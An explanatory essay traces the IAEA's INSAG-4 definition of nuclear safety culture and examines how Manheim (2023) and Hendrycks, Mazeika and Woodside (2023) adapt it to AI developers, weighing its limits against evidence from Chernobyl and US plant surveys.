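# How AI safety proposals use the nuclear industry's definition of safety culture (INSAG-4)

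## What INSAG-4 says safety culture is

Safety culture is the mix of attitudes, habits and working arrangements that determine how seriously an organization takes safety from day to day. The term comes from the nuclear industry. Its best-known definition is in *Safety Culture* (1991), a report of about thirty pages published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and usually called by its series number, INSAG-4. The IAEA is the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and issues safety standards for them. INSAG is its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the agency's Director General. Since 2023, writers on AI safety have applied the group's ideas to companies that build advanced AI. Some quote the definition, and others draw on it through later nuclear documents.

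### From Chernobyl to a definition

INSAG first used the term a few months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. That August, Soviet specialists explained the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna, and INSAG took about a week to write up what it had heard as the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The report's list of conclusions includes the phrase "nuclear safety culture" in quotation marks but doesn't define it. INSAG wrote that a plant needs this culture as well as properly approved procedures. It called the culture a "reinforcement process" to use alongside disciplinary measures, which is quite different from what the term came to mean.

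Two years later, in a report on basic safety principles (INSAG-3), the group made safety culture a fundamental principle of management and described it as the "personal dedication and accountability of all individuals" whose work bears on plant safety. The term caught on, but in the foreword to INSAG-4 the Director General conceded that its meaning was still open to interpretation and that guidance was lacking on how to assess it. People who had read INSAG-3 wanted a definition they could check against a particular plant. So in 1991 the group's fourteen members had to define safety culture and explain how to tell whether an organization had it. They wrote as advisers, mainly for senior managers, and the report is not one of the IAEA's safety standards.

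INSAG-4 defines safety culture as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures, "as an overriding priority", that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group that wrote the report said it had composed this sentence carefully, and each part adds to its meaning.

The 1988 description put individuals first, though it also mentioned "corporate self-regulation in safety matters". INSAG-4 names both organizations and individuals in the definition itself, which rules out the idea that a plant can get its safety culture only by hiring conscientious people. The definition also covers both "characteristics" and "attitudes", so safety culture includes reporting lines and budgets as well as the frame of mind of someone reading a gauge.

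"Overriding priority" applies when safety conflicts with something else the organization wants, usually output. INSAG-4 is not quite consistent about how strong this priority is, so a company borrowing the idea could quote a stronger or a weaker version. It says an operating company's policy should give plant safety the utmost priority, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules". Some pages later, it makes the much weaker statement that concern for safety "may on occasion override production objectives".

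The last part of the definition says that issues should receive attention in proportion to their significance. Not every issue deserves a shutdown, and the IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998), a practical supplement to INSAG-4, acknowledges that someone always has to decide which issues to address first with the resources available. This is compatible with giving safety overriding priority, because significance determines how much attention an issue deserves, and the priority means that the issue gets that much even when it is expensive. But an issue gets the right amount of attention only if someone judges its significance correctly. According to INSAG's 1986 account, the staff at Chernobyl thought the fatal test was an electrical matter with no bearing on reactor safety, and so paid little attention to its safety.

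### The framework

INSAG divides safety culture into two components: a framework that management has to provide, and the way staff respond to it. INSAG-4 describes good practice in the present tense, as though every plant already followed it, which can mislead readers. For example, "Adequate resources are devoted to safety" is a recommendation, not a description of any real plant.

The framework starts at the policy level, with the people who run the organization. They are subject to the law, and INSAG expects governments to give regulators enough staff, money and power, and to protect them from undue interference. The organization gives all staff a safety policy statement that publicly commits top management to safety. It makes clear who is responsible for what through short reporting lines and written duties. A large organization also has an independent internal unit that monitors safety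 and reports to senior management, so that its findings reach beyond the people it monitors. The resources an organization provides include money, equipment and enough experienced staff to do safety work "without undue haste or pressure".

The policy level also includes what INSAG calls self-regulation. The organization regularly reviews its own practices, from staff appointments to design changes, and brings in competent people from outside the normal chain of command to get a fresh view. It should present these reviews as help for the people doing the work rather than as a search for someone to blame. Senior managers should also show their commitment in person, for example by making nuclear safety an important item at board meetings.

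The next level down is management. Managers write down each person's responsibilities and compare the descriptions to find gaps and overlaps. They control working practices through up-to-date documents, from policy directives to detailed procedures, and check that people follow them. Training has to cover both technique and what mistakes could lead to, because people who do not understand a risk will not give it the attention it warrants. Managers also audit all of this, ideally with help from experts in other departments or organizations.

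INSAG discusses rewards and sanctions under the same heading and admits that they require a "delicate balance". Incentives at a plant should not depend on output alone, or staff will conclude that management values output more than safety. Managers should treat errors chiefly as something to learn from and encourage people to report their own. They still have to discipline people for gross negligence or repeated failure. But if they punish too readily, people start to hide their errors, and the plant can't learn from them.

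### The individual response

INSAG calls its pages on individuals especially important because so many people at a plant carry some responsibility for safety. It asks individuals for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Being rigorous and prudent means knowing and following the procedures, stopping to think when a problem arises, and not taking shortcuts. Communication includes asking others for information and passing it on, recording both routine and unusual results, and proposing improvements.

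INSAG-4 is most concrete about the questioning attitude. Paragraph 60 lists eleven questions for a person to consider before beginning any task that bears on safety. A trained person answers most of them automatically on a routine job. A new kind of job needs slower thought, and if it matters for safety, it also needs written procedures that clarify the questions beforehand.

The Chernobyl test can serve as a worked example, which INSAG-4 lacks. The details here come from INSAG's 1986 report, whose account the group later revised in INSAG-7. The engineers wanted to know whether a turbine generator, still spinning down after its steam supply stopped, could power essential equipment until the standby diesel generators took over. Electrical specialists had proposed the test and supplied the procedure. Suppose an operator on the night shift goes through some of the questions.

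- "Do I understand the task?" The operator may well understand the electrical part. But the plan also calls for running the reactor at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, when full power is 3,200, and for using the main coolant pumps as the electrical load. So this is a test of the reactor too, whatever its title.

- "What are the responsibilities of others?" The station's safety technology group should have given formal approval before the staff went ahead. It had not, and a phone call would have revealed that.

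- "Are there any unusual circumstances?" By the time the test begins there are several. Power has fallen too low, and the operators have managed to bring it back only to 200 megawatts, by pulling out many of the control rods that hold the nuclear reaction in check. Station rules forbid continuous operation below 700.

- "What can go wrong?" At such low power, a reactor of this type is unstable. A rise in power makes more steam in the core, and the steam pushes the power up further.

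- "What do I do if a fault occurs?" Very little, by now. The operators have disabled automatic shutdowns that might have interrupted the test, and with almost all the rods out of the core a manual shutdown cannot work quickly.

Noticing the unusual circumstances was reason enough for an operator to stop. INSAG judged that the staff should have shut the reactor down at once when the monitoring computer showed how little control rod capacity they had in reserve. "What can go wrong?" is a harder question, because operators can answer it only if someone has taught them how the reactor behaves at low power. Another of the eleven questions is "Do I have the necessary knowledge to proceed?", and an operator who honestly answers no has to go back to the framework, to training and to colleagues who know more. The individual half of safety culture therefore depends heavily on the half that management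 provides.

### Tangible evidence

INSAG-4 goes beyond describing a good organization and the good people in it, because INSAG expected everyone in the industry to recognize themselves in such a description and reply, "But this is what we do already". INSAG also thought good practices were insufficient if people applied them mechanically. It wanted staff to carry out their duties with alertness, thought, knowledge, sound judgement and a sense of accountability, none of which appear on an organization chart.

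INSAG-4 has a long section on what it calls tangible evidence. It argues that attitudes cannot be seen directly but have visible effects, from which an assessor can infer them. For example, when safety checks delay a plant's restart, managers who discuss the delay with their staff and explain why safety came first show their priorities in a way that a policy statement cannot. The group also places high value on improvements that start locally, such as staff beginning to report errors even when nothing came of them. The numbers it lists to watch include unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure, pending work orders and how long safety systems were out of service.

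The weak point is the inference from manifestations back to attitudes. INSAG starts from the view that attitudes "lead naturally to tangible manifestations", and offers little argument for it. Even if that is true, the manifestations do not prove the attitudes, because a bored employee can fill in a logbook perfectly, as the group's own warning about mechanical practice implies.

The appendix partly addresses this. It contains 143 numbered questions, many of them several questions in one, and readers may add their own. INSAG says the questions are meant to encourage self-examination "rather than to provide a checklist for Yes/No answers". Some would be easy to satisfy on paper, such as whether the company has issued a safety policy statement. The better ones call for specific cases: whether the training staff can name operating errors that led them to change a course, whether a candidate's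 attitude to safety has ever decided a promotion to management, and what an operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake. An organization that only goes through the motions will find these harder to answer, though a well-rehearsed one might still manage.

Of the 143 questions, 105 concern the organizations that operate plants. Eight concern research organizations, the kind in the report that most resembles an AI laboratory. Several of the eight would suit any laboratory. Do researchers state the limitations of their results? Is there a way to report new findings that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis? If the first person told does nothing, what route of appeal is open, and how often does anyone use it? Does the organization regularly publish in peer-reviewed journals?

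The resemblance has limits. The researchers INSAG describes produce knowledge that others use to judge whether a plant is safe, but the plant and its hazards belong to someone else. When INSAG asks them to watch for "misuse" of their work, it means that an analyst might apply their data beyond the range of the experiments, whereas people in AI tend to use the word to mean that someone might use the work to do harm. A company that trains a powerful model and also sells access to it is researcher, designer and operator at once, so the 105 questions for operators also apply to it and arguably matter more.

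### The later wording

The IAEA kept the 1991 definition unchanged for some years. The 1998 supplement repeated it word for word and suggested that the nuclear industry's experience could also be useful to hospitals that offer radiotherapy and factories that use radiation sources. INSAG quoted the definition again in 2002, in the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, and also described safety culture more plainly as "the way we do things around here".

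The IAEA's 2007 safety glossary has the broader phrase "protection and safety issues" where the original has "nuclear plant safety issues". The broader version is therefore at least nine years older than the IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (GSR Part 2, 2016), to which people often credit it. GSR Part 2 sets requirements, whereas INSAG had given advice. The glossary entry in *Safety culture* (2019), from the international commission on radiological protection's ICRPaedia, is one place that credits GSR Part 2. A more recent variant on the IAEA's website adds "behaviours" to the characteristics and attitudes, and "institutions" to the organizations and individuals.

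Within the agency, the change is smaller than it looks. The IAEA's safety standards use "safety" to mean protection against radiation risks and the safety of whatever gives rise to them, and its 2022 glossary still excludes "non-radiation-related aspects of safety" from the term. Outsiders can't tell this from the definition alone. Because the definition no longer mentions a nuclear plant, a writer on AI can quote it unchanged.

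## Applying the definition to AI developers: David Manheim's 2023 paper

A definition of safety culture that no longer mentions nuclear plants can still rest on assumptions that hold mainly at nuclear plants. David Manheim, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, raised several of these assumptions in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI: Perspectives and Challenges*, a 2023 preprint. He wants AI companies to develop a safety culture, and most of his points are about why they will find it hard.

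Manheim starts by arguing that without a safety culture, where people at a company care about safety, most other safety measures turn into box-ticking, or the company finds a way round them, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests. If people do care, audits, standards and risk analysis can help them. INSAG had a similar worry about people applying good practices mechanically. Manheim goes further by making culture a condition for many other AI safety proposals to work. It can't be a condition for all of them, since people who don't care about safety may still obey a rule if an inspector is likely to catch them breaking it.

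It is less clear which nuclear definition Manheim relied on. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the recent wording, with "behaviours" and "institutions", and cites both page 2 of his preprint and an IAEA web page. Manheim probably discusses the definition on that page, but the shared footnote doesn't show which version he used. His later work draws on newer nuclear documents than INSAG-4. On nuclear safety culture, *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 IAEA publication and three levels of culture: visible artifacts, professed values and underlying assumptions. The artifacts are close to what INSAG-4 calls tangible evidence. The choice of wording matters little for AI, because all the versions end with issues getting the attention "warranted by their significance", which is the hardest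 part to apply.

### The obstacles

Manheim argues that safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which AI in general lacks. Suppose one company puts its best people on preventing biased answers and regards loss of control over AI as science fiction, while another does the reverse. Both can say in good faith that safety has overriding priority and that each issue gets the attention it deserves, and INSAG-4's definition provides no way to choose between them. Nuclear plant staff can also misjudge an issue's significance, as they did at Chernobyl, but they broadly agree on what they are trying to prevent and can use reactor physics to work out which events lead to it. INSAG could leave this out of the definition because its readers already knew it.

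A single AI developer can decide which risks count as significant more easily than the whole industry can. INSAG-4's framework begins with a policy statement, and a developer could use one to specify which risks its staff must treat as significant. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, found similar advice in the literature on domestic safety regulation, which recommends setting categories of risk and acceptable thresholds in advance. With such a policy, staff could tell when an issue was getting too little attention, but it would not help outsiders who thought management had picked the wrong risks.

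Manheim next argues that people pay more attention to a risk when they meet it constantly or would suffer from it themselves. He says most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than those responsible. This weakens the questioning attitude, because someone who has never seen anything go badly wrong has little to draw on when asking "What can go wrong?" Serious nuclear accidents are also extremely rare, so rarity can't be the whole difference. The nuclear industry compensates by tracking smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, that happen often enough to learn from. AI companies could do the same, and they already had some material in 2023, when one reader sent Manheim a list of chatbots that had gone wrong, including Microsoft's Tay and a wellness chatbot called Tessa. It is harder to change who gets hurt, because an engineer who trains a model may be no more exposed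 to the harm than anyone else, while a plant operator works near the reactor.

Most safety cultures also depend on routines, such as checklists and exercises, that deal with current hazards. Manheim thinks routines don't suit most AI risks, so companies can't use them to reinforce the culture. The rigorous and prudent approach is the hardest part of INSAG-4 to apply, because nobody can write a procedure for a capability that nobody foresaw. The questioning attitude is easier to apply, because INSAG's eleven questions don't mention any particular hazard. Much more of the work is new at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant, so following INSAG's advice for unfamiliar jobs would be possible but expensive.

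Manheim says AI companies inherited norms of openness from academia, along with little practice in considering the risks of their own work. Start-ups passed on the wish to "move fast and break things", which is close to the opposite of INSAG's demand for enough resources to work without undue haste. The academic influence looks more mixed. An open laboratory will do well on several of INSAG's questions for research organizations, but openness becomes a hazard when the published material could do harm, a case INSAG-4 doesn't cover. Manheim adds that cultures are hard to change once established, so a company that waits to address its culture makes the job harder.

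Manheim also complains that companies aren't hiring people who care about safety culture, and that managers who want to prioritize safety can't make up for a large staff who don't. These complaints concern the half of INSAG-4 about individuals. He in effect applies INSAG's question about promotions to recruitment and assumes the answer is no. His claim about hiring covers a whole industry, so it is difficult to check from outside.

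The last obstacle is profit, which can conflict with giving safety "overriding priority". Manheim contrasts AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where he thinks people clearly understand that safety is critical and that everything stops if there is a safety problem. This overstates how far airlines put safety first. The US National Academies note in a 2024 report on aviation that companies must be profitable to survive and that an airline can be completely safe only by not operating. Manheim and colleagues draw the contrast better when they write that in aviation and nuclear power, "safety failures are business failures". A crash is terrible for an airline's business, so the safer decision is often also the more profitable one. This will be true less often at an AI company if other people bear most of the harm.

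Hatz's review covers a wider set of differences between AI and nuclear technology, including the speed of AI progress, the dominance of private companies, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the lack of a global consensus on AI risks like the one on nuclear risks that followed Hiroshima. Hatz nevertheless defends the analogy, because many authors use it to supply concepts, to warn of policies that failed or to make radical proposals thinkable, and none of those uses requires the two technologies to be very similar. Hatz also finds the work on domestic safety regulation, where safety culture comes up, quite optimistic.

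Safety culture is partly a set of working practices, and copying practices requires the two industries to be more alike than borrowing a concept does. An AI researcher can understand and adopt a questioning attitude without knowing anything about reactors, so INSAG-4's vocabulary transfers well, but its routines transfer less well. Its standard that safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance can't be applied to AI until someone lists the risks.

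### The remedies, and whether they are circular

Manheim's remedies mostly address the lack of routine. Companies that can't rehearse for the harms in question need some other regular activity that keeps safety in view. He suggests risk analysis methods that identify future risks early, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and audits. He also wants industry leaders to commit to prioritizing safety. Two years later, most developers had put little about risk culture in their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 8 of 12 companies a score of 10% or lower for risk culture.

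Manheim says that audits are most useful once a company already prioritizes safety, but he also proposes audits as a way to build a safety culture. This seems circular, since a company with neither would have nowhere to start. In the 2025 paper, Manheim and colleagues discuss both how culture affects audits and how audits affect culture. They argue that if a company sees an audit as hostile or superfluous, it will ignore the problems the audit uncovers, fix as little as possible, or deceive the auditors, whereas a company that values safety will work the findings into its plans.

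I think the circle is looser than it looks, because people outside the company can also use an audit.

In 2023, Manheim saw some near-term promise in audits that make a lack of safety common knowledge, because customers, regulators and the public find out what the auditors saw even if the company ignores it. The 2025 paper develops this idea with a rule from financial accounting. Auditors should report the safety failures they find even if the company fixes them before release, just as financial auditors report a misstatement instead of quietly having it corrected. They should also expect to see records of failures that the company caught itself, and treat the absence of such records as a warning sign, which makes the audit a test of culture too.

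None of this works if the company controls the audit and keeps the report to itself. Manheim and colleagues therefore propose an AI Audit Standards Board, an independent body partly modeled on the boards that set accounting standards. It would maintain standards for how auditors examine AI companies, with industry, regulators and the public all taking part. The board would have to keep revising its standards because, they argue, a standard that suited ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. Auditors would examine the development process and the company's governance and culture, as well as the finished model.

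A board like this could keep auditors honest, but someone still has to get a reluctant company to submit to an audit. Manheim and colleagues say that change requires the industry to accept the standards, and a company that accepts them willingly probably has some safety culture already. The others would first need outside pressure, most obviously from a law.

A company that adopts every remedy might still not develop a safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, repeats a warning by the sociologist Susan Silbey that engineers tend to treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. On this view, culture makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but doesn't perform safety actions. A company could buy audits and red-teaming and still have junior staff who keep quiet.

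### Does safety culture make nuclear plants safer?

Manheim bases his hope on the claim that culture can transform an industry. The preprint's prototypical example is nuclear power after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when investigators blamed culture as well as technical failures, and public pressure led to major reforms. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) quotes the investigation by the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety "are not hardware problems, they are management problems". The investigation took place several years before INSAG used the term "safety culture".

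A reader of Manheim's argument objected that the two worst reactor accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, both came after these reforms. One reply is that the reforms were American and the accidents happened in the Soviet Union and Japan. This works well for Chernobyl but less well for Fukushima, because by 2011 two decades had passed since INSAG-4 and the IAEA had promoted safety culture internationally. The reply also narrows the original claim, because if a change of culture in one country does little for plants in another, AI companies in several countries might each have to make that change separately.

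Even the American improvement doesn't show how much safety culture contributed, because other factors were at work at the same time. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, reports that performance improved consistently over 20 years. It credits the utilities' safety culture, but also the strength and independence of the regulator (the NRC), the NRC's focus on risk, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that promotes high standards.

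A comparison of plants under the same regulator is more informative. In *Safety Culture: A Survey of the State-of-the-Art* (2002), Sorensen described a "widespread belief" that safety culture contributes to safety, and argued that research could not progress until someone had established the link. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and INPO, tested the link with an online survey in the summer of 2010. They invited about 100 people at each of 63 plant sites, 97% of those operating in the United States, and got 2,876 usable responses. Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers to 60 statements into a score for each site and compared it with the site's record in 2010 and 2011.

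The table gives the correlations for six of their eleven measures. A negative number means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
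| Rate of human errors that caused events | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the eleven measures correlated significantly with survey scores in 2010 and seven did in 2011, but only three did in both years. The relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.37 means that survey scores and shutdowns share about 14% of their variation, and by 2011 that share had fallen to about 7%. Morrow and colleagues summarize earlier studies in other industries, which found that safety culture accounted for 5 to 15% of the variation in accident and injury rates.

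These correlations can't show that culture caused the better records. Staff know how their plant has been doing, and a run of shutdowns may lower their opinion of its culture. Using the 2010 survey to predict 2011 records helps with this, but a plant with a lasting problem, such as poor equipment, could do badly on the survey and in both years' records. Some of the eleven measures also count findings that NRC inspectors had already linked to themes related to safety culture, so the study partly compares one judgement of culture with another. None of the measures counts serious accidents, because there are far too few to study, and this is a large gap for anyone worried about an AI catastrophe.

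The separate parts of the survey are also relevant to Manheim's point about hiring. Scores for questioning attitude and decision-making correlated significantly with the plants' records most often. Scores for personal responsibility for safety rarely did, and they averaged 6.5 out of 7, so nearly everyone agreed that raising concerns was their job. The plants still differed in how well they ran, which is some evidence that hiring people who say they care about safety isn't enough. But because almost everyone in the industry says this, the survey can't show what happens where few people do.

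The survey took place three decades after Three Mile Island, by which time the plants had long been able to work on their culture, so it compares better and worse safety cultures that already existed. Manheim asks how a company creates one in the first place, and the nuclear industry offers less guidance on that. PNNL, a US government laboratory, ended a review for the NRC by calling for more attention to how organizations create, maintain and strengthen their safety cultures.

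## Prescribing attitudes and priorities: Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside

Manheim's preprint mostly explains why AI companies will find it hard to build a safety culture. In the same year, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, described how people in such a company should think and act. Their paper, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, is written for a general audience and sorts the dangers into four groups: malicious use, an AI race between companies or countries, organizational risks, and rogue AIs that people can't control. It discusses safety culture under organizational risks, meaning accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them.

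They argue that such accidents would happen even if nobody meant harm and there was no competitive pressure. Their examples include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when the space race had largely faded, and the 1979 release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 66 people after failures of procedure and maintenance. They also describe a small AI accident at OpenAI, where researchers training a model to give helpful, uplifting responses accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while tidying the code. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

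These examples show that a developer's organization matters, but two of them are weak evidence about accidents that happen without outside pressure. Chernobyl had no competitors, yet INSAG later listed a regulator too weak to counter "pressures for production" among the wider problems. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves blame the Challenger disaster on a culture of keeping up the pace of launches. If an organization can be under pressure to produce without having a rival, ending the race between AI companies would not remove the need for a rule that safety comes before output.

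### What they ask of a developer

Hendrycks and colleagues write that people in a strong safety culture "view safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work". Everyone in the organization has to internalize its rules and procedures, because having them isn't enough. Leaders are committed to safety, every individual takes personal responsibility for it, and people can discuss risks openly without fear of retribution. Organizations also have to guard against alarm fatigue, where people stop reacting to warnings because there are so many.

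The contrast between an objective and a constraint is mainly about motive. People tend to look for ways round a constraint, but they may pursue an objective even when nobody is checking. INSAG wanted something similar when it asked for more than good practice applied mechanically. But "key objective" is a weaker statement of priority than INSAG's "overriding priority", because a company can have several key objectives, such as revenue and speed, and trade safety off against them. INSAG was in effect asking for a constraint when it asked operating companies to let safety override production schedules if necessary.

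### The route from INSAG-4

Hendrycks and colleagues do not cite INSAG-4 in their discussion of safety culture. They cite Manheim and the engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote *Engineering a Safer World*, on the importance of safety culture. They cite a US National Research Council study of the Fukushima accident for the list of traits. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), which sets out what the commission expects of everyone who handles nuclear materials under its authority, for the questioning attitude.

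The last of these borrowings is almost word for word. The NRC wants individuals to "avoid complacency and continuously challenge existing conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might result in error or inappropriate action. Hendrycks and colleagues omit the warning about complacency but otherwise want the same thing, that individuals "continuously challenge current conditions and activities" to find discrepancies that might lead to errors or inappropriate actions.

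INSAG-4 (1991) instead describes the questioning attitude as a list of questions to consider before starting a task, such as "Do I need any assistance?" The 2011 version requires constant vigilance, which is harder to practise and check than a set of questions for a particular moment, because nobody can challenge everything all the time.

In 2008 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to extend the agency's safety culture policy to cover security. The NRC's 2009 draft definition was nearly identical to INSAG-4's, as the comparison table *Safety Culture Definitions* shows. The draft added "behaviors" and "security" and dropped the word "plant". In February 2010, a workshop of people from power plants, hospitals, other industries and the public agreed on a new definition, and the NRC adopted it. It defines safety culture as the "core values and behaviors" that result from a shared commitment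 to emphasize safety over competing goals. The new definition omits INSAG's phrase about attention and significance, though one of the NRC's traits still requires people to deal with problems "commensurate with their significance".

The workshop also agreed on eight traits of a good safety culture, which did not include a questioning attitude. The NRC staff wanted a trait that dealt with complacency, and they added "Questioning Attitude" as the ninth after a study by INPO, the industry body, found strong support for it among plant personnel. They had in mind failures such as one after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the agency ordered tighter security at nuclear facilities but security officers at one plant slept in a "ready room" while on shift. The NRC said that most of the security weaknesses it found in those years involved problems such as complacency and the lack of a questioning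 attitude.

INSAG's 1988 report put "an inherently questioning attitude" next to "the prevention of complacency", and INSAG-4 quotes both phrases. So the idea probably passed from INSAG to the AI paper through the American nuclear industry and its regulator, the NRC, although the NRC doesn't trace the trait to INSAG.

The NRC can't enforce the policy statement, and it did not design the traits for use in inspections. It said it could monitor organizations' performance but would leave them to monitor their own values. Inspectors check a nuclear plant's performance under other rules, and an AI developer doesn't gain that oversight by copying the traits.

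Manheim's influence is easiest to see in the closing summary of the discussion of organizational risks. There Hendrycks and colleagues repeat, without adding evidence, Manheim's points about box-ticking, inherited norms that are hard to change, and hiring people who don't care about safety. They mention the pressure to "publish or perish", whereas Manheim was worried about academic openness. The claim about hiring therefore has no more support from the two works together than from Manheim's alone.

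### Would a questioning attitude have prevented Chernobyl?

Hendrycks and colleagues use Chernobyl to illustrate the questioning attitude, which they think "might have prevented the explosion" if someone had applied it during the test. Their source for the accident is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, which revises INSAG's 1986 account in ways that make the paper's claim harder to defend.

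In 1986 Soviet experts blamed the accident almost entirely on the operators, and INSAG found their explanation plausible. By 1992 it had learned that some of the supposed violations weren't violations. For example, no rule prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts, though INSAG thought one should have. Normal procedures also required the operators to disable one of the automatic shutdowns at low power. INSAG also withdrew its earlier claim that this shutdown would have saved the reactor.

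The operators also lacked two vital facts, the first of which was about the control rods. They knew they were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought the purpose was to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that with fewer rods in the core, extra steam would push the power up more strongly. They also could not easily keep track of the number, because the equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a cycle.

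The second fact was that the emergency shutdown could make things worse. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbs neutrons, so inserting a fully withdrawn rod at first increased the reaction at the bottom of the core. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered this in 1983. The chief design engineer told other plants and said design changes would follow, but made none. A Soviet commission, whose report INSAG reprinted, concluded that the designers had not told the operators how dangerous it was to have too few rods in the core.

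If an operator that night had asked INSAG's question "What do I do if a fault occurs?", the obvious answer would have been to press the emergency shutdown button. The commission thought that operators had every right to expect it to work. But INSAG now thought that inserting the rods, as the button did, had probably been a decisive factor in the accident, so the obvious answer to a good question would have been disastrous.

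INSAG still faulted the operators. When they couldn't bring the reactor up to the planned power, they "did not stop and think" but changed the test on the spot, which INSAG considered the most reprehensible thing they did. The low power was reason enough to stop, whatever they knew about the rods. The Soviet commission thought the accident might not have happened at the planned 700 megawatts, though nobody had yet done the studies to confirm it. So a questioning attitude might have prevented the explosion if it had led the operators to stop when the plan failed, even though it could not have revealed what was wrong with the rods.

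The claim is more convincing if it applies to the designers and regulators. INSAG concluded that safety culture was just as deficient in design, construction and regulation as in the control room. The designers had three years to act on the discovery at Ignalina. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the reactor's design flaws, but the question they wish someone had raised is whether the reactor was safe during the test.

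At Chernobyl, some people knew the crucial facts but didn't pass them on to the operators, so better communication might have been enough. AI developers may be in a worse position because, as Hendrycks and colleagues stress, even they don't understand the inner workings of their systems. An employee who asks what can go wrong may find that nobody in the company knows. In that case, a questioning attitude helps only if the company is willing to do more research or to stop.

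Another nuclear example from Hendrycks and colleagues, about missiles, is less well supported. They write that Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, disclosed that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to "00000000". They present this disputed claim as fact and don't mention the Air Force's denial, although the article they cite, by Dan Lamothe in 2014, has the headline "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'". Blair may still be right, since the Air Force has an obvious reason to deny such a story.

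### Safety against speed

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's main real example of putting speed ahead of safety is the Challenger disaster. NASA launched the shuttle despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. INSAG's rule about production and project schedules is meant for decisions like this.

Hendrycks and colleagues also invent a story about an AI company that hires a chief risk officer only to comply with regulation. The officer warns that the safeguards against misuse won't be strong enough for the next model, which could make hacking into critical systems much easier. The other executives reply that competitors do less and that the safeguards will improve before release, and the officer reluctantly signs off. A few months after the release, an inexperienced hacker uses the model to get unusually far into a bank's network before failing. The company fixes that problem and plans a larger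 model. When the officer objects again, the chief executive says things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns but has signed a non-disparagement agreement, so the public hears nothing. Terrorists then use the new model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

A policy statement like INSAG's would have given the officer something to cite, but its reporting structure might not have helped. The independent safety units in INSAG-4 report to senior management, and in the story senior management hears the warning twice and rejects it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Reporting to the board would help if the board was more worried than the executives. They also want the risk officer to review every important decision carefully, but the officer in the story did that. Neither INSAG nor Hendrycks and colleagues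 propose giving the safety staff the power to stop a project.

The officer also had nobody outside the company to turn to. Since 1996 the NRC has expected employers to let staff raise safety concerns with the regulator as well as with their managers, without fear of retaliation.

INSAG asks only for "adequate" resources, but Hendrycks and colleagues want a substantial share of a company's staff and budget to go into safety research, "say, at least 30 percent of research scientists". They don't explain how they chose 30 percent, though they note that there are fifty papers on general AI capabilities for every paper on AI safety.

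A numerical target is easier to check than "adequate", but a company can meet it by relabelling its work. For example, training a model to satisfy its users makes it less toxic but also more capable, so a company could call this safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety research has to improve safety relative to general capabilities, and that companies should measure both. To count safety researchers honestly, someone would therefore have to judge what each project achieves.

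### Additions and omissions

Some of what they add suits AI better than INSAG-4 does. INSAG-4 assumes that nearly all problems at a nuclear plant come from human error. AI developers also have to worry about people who want to steal or misuse their models. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask for a security mindset, which means looking at a system as an attacker would and planning for the worst case. The NRC had already made a similar change when it extended its safety culture policy to security.

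They also recommend learning from high reliability organizations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with very few catastrophes. These organizations study near misses, encourage people to report every mistake, and practise dealing with surprises. These habits would give AI safety some of the routine that Manheim thought it lacked.

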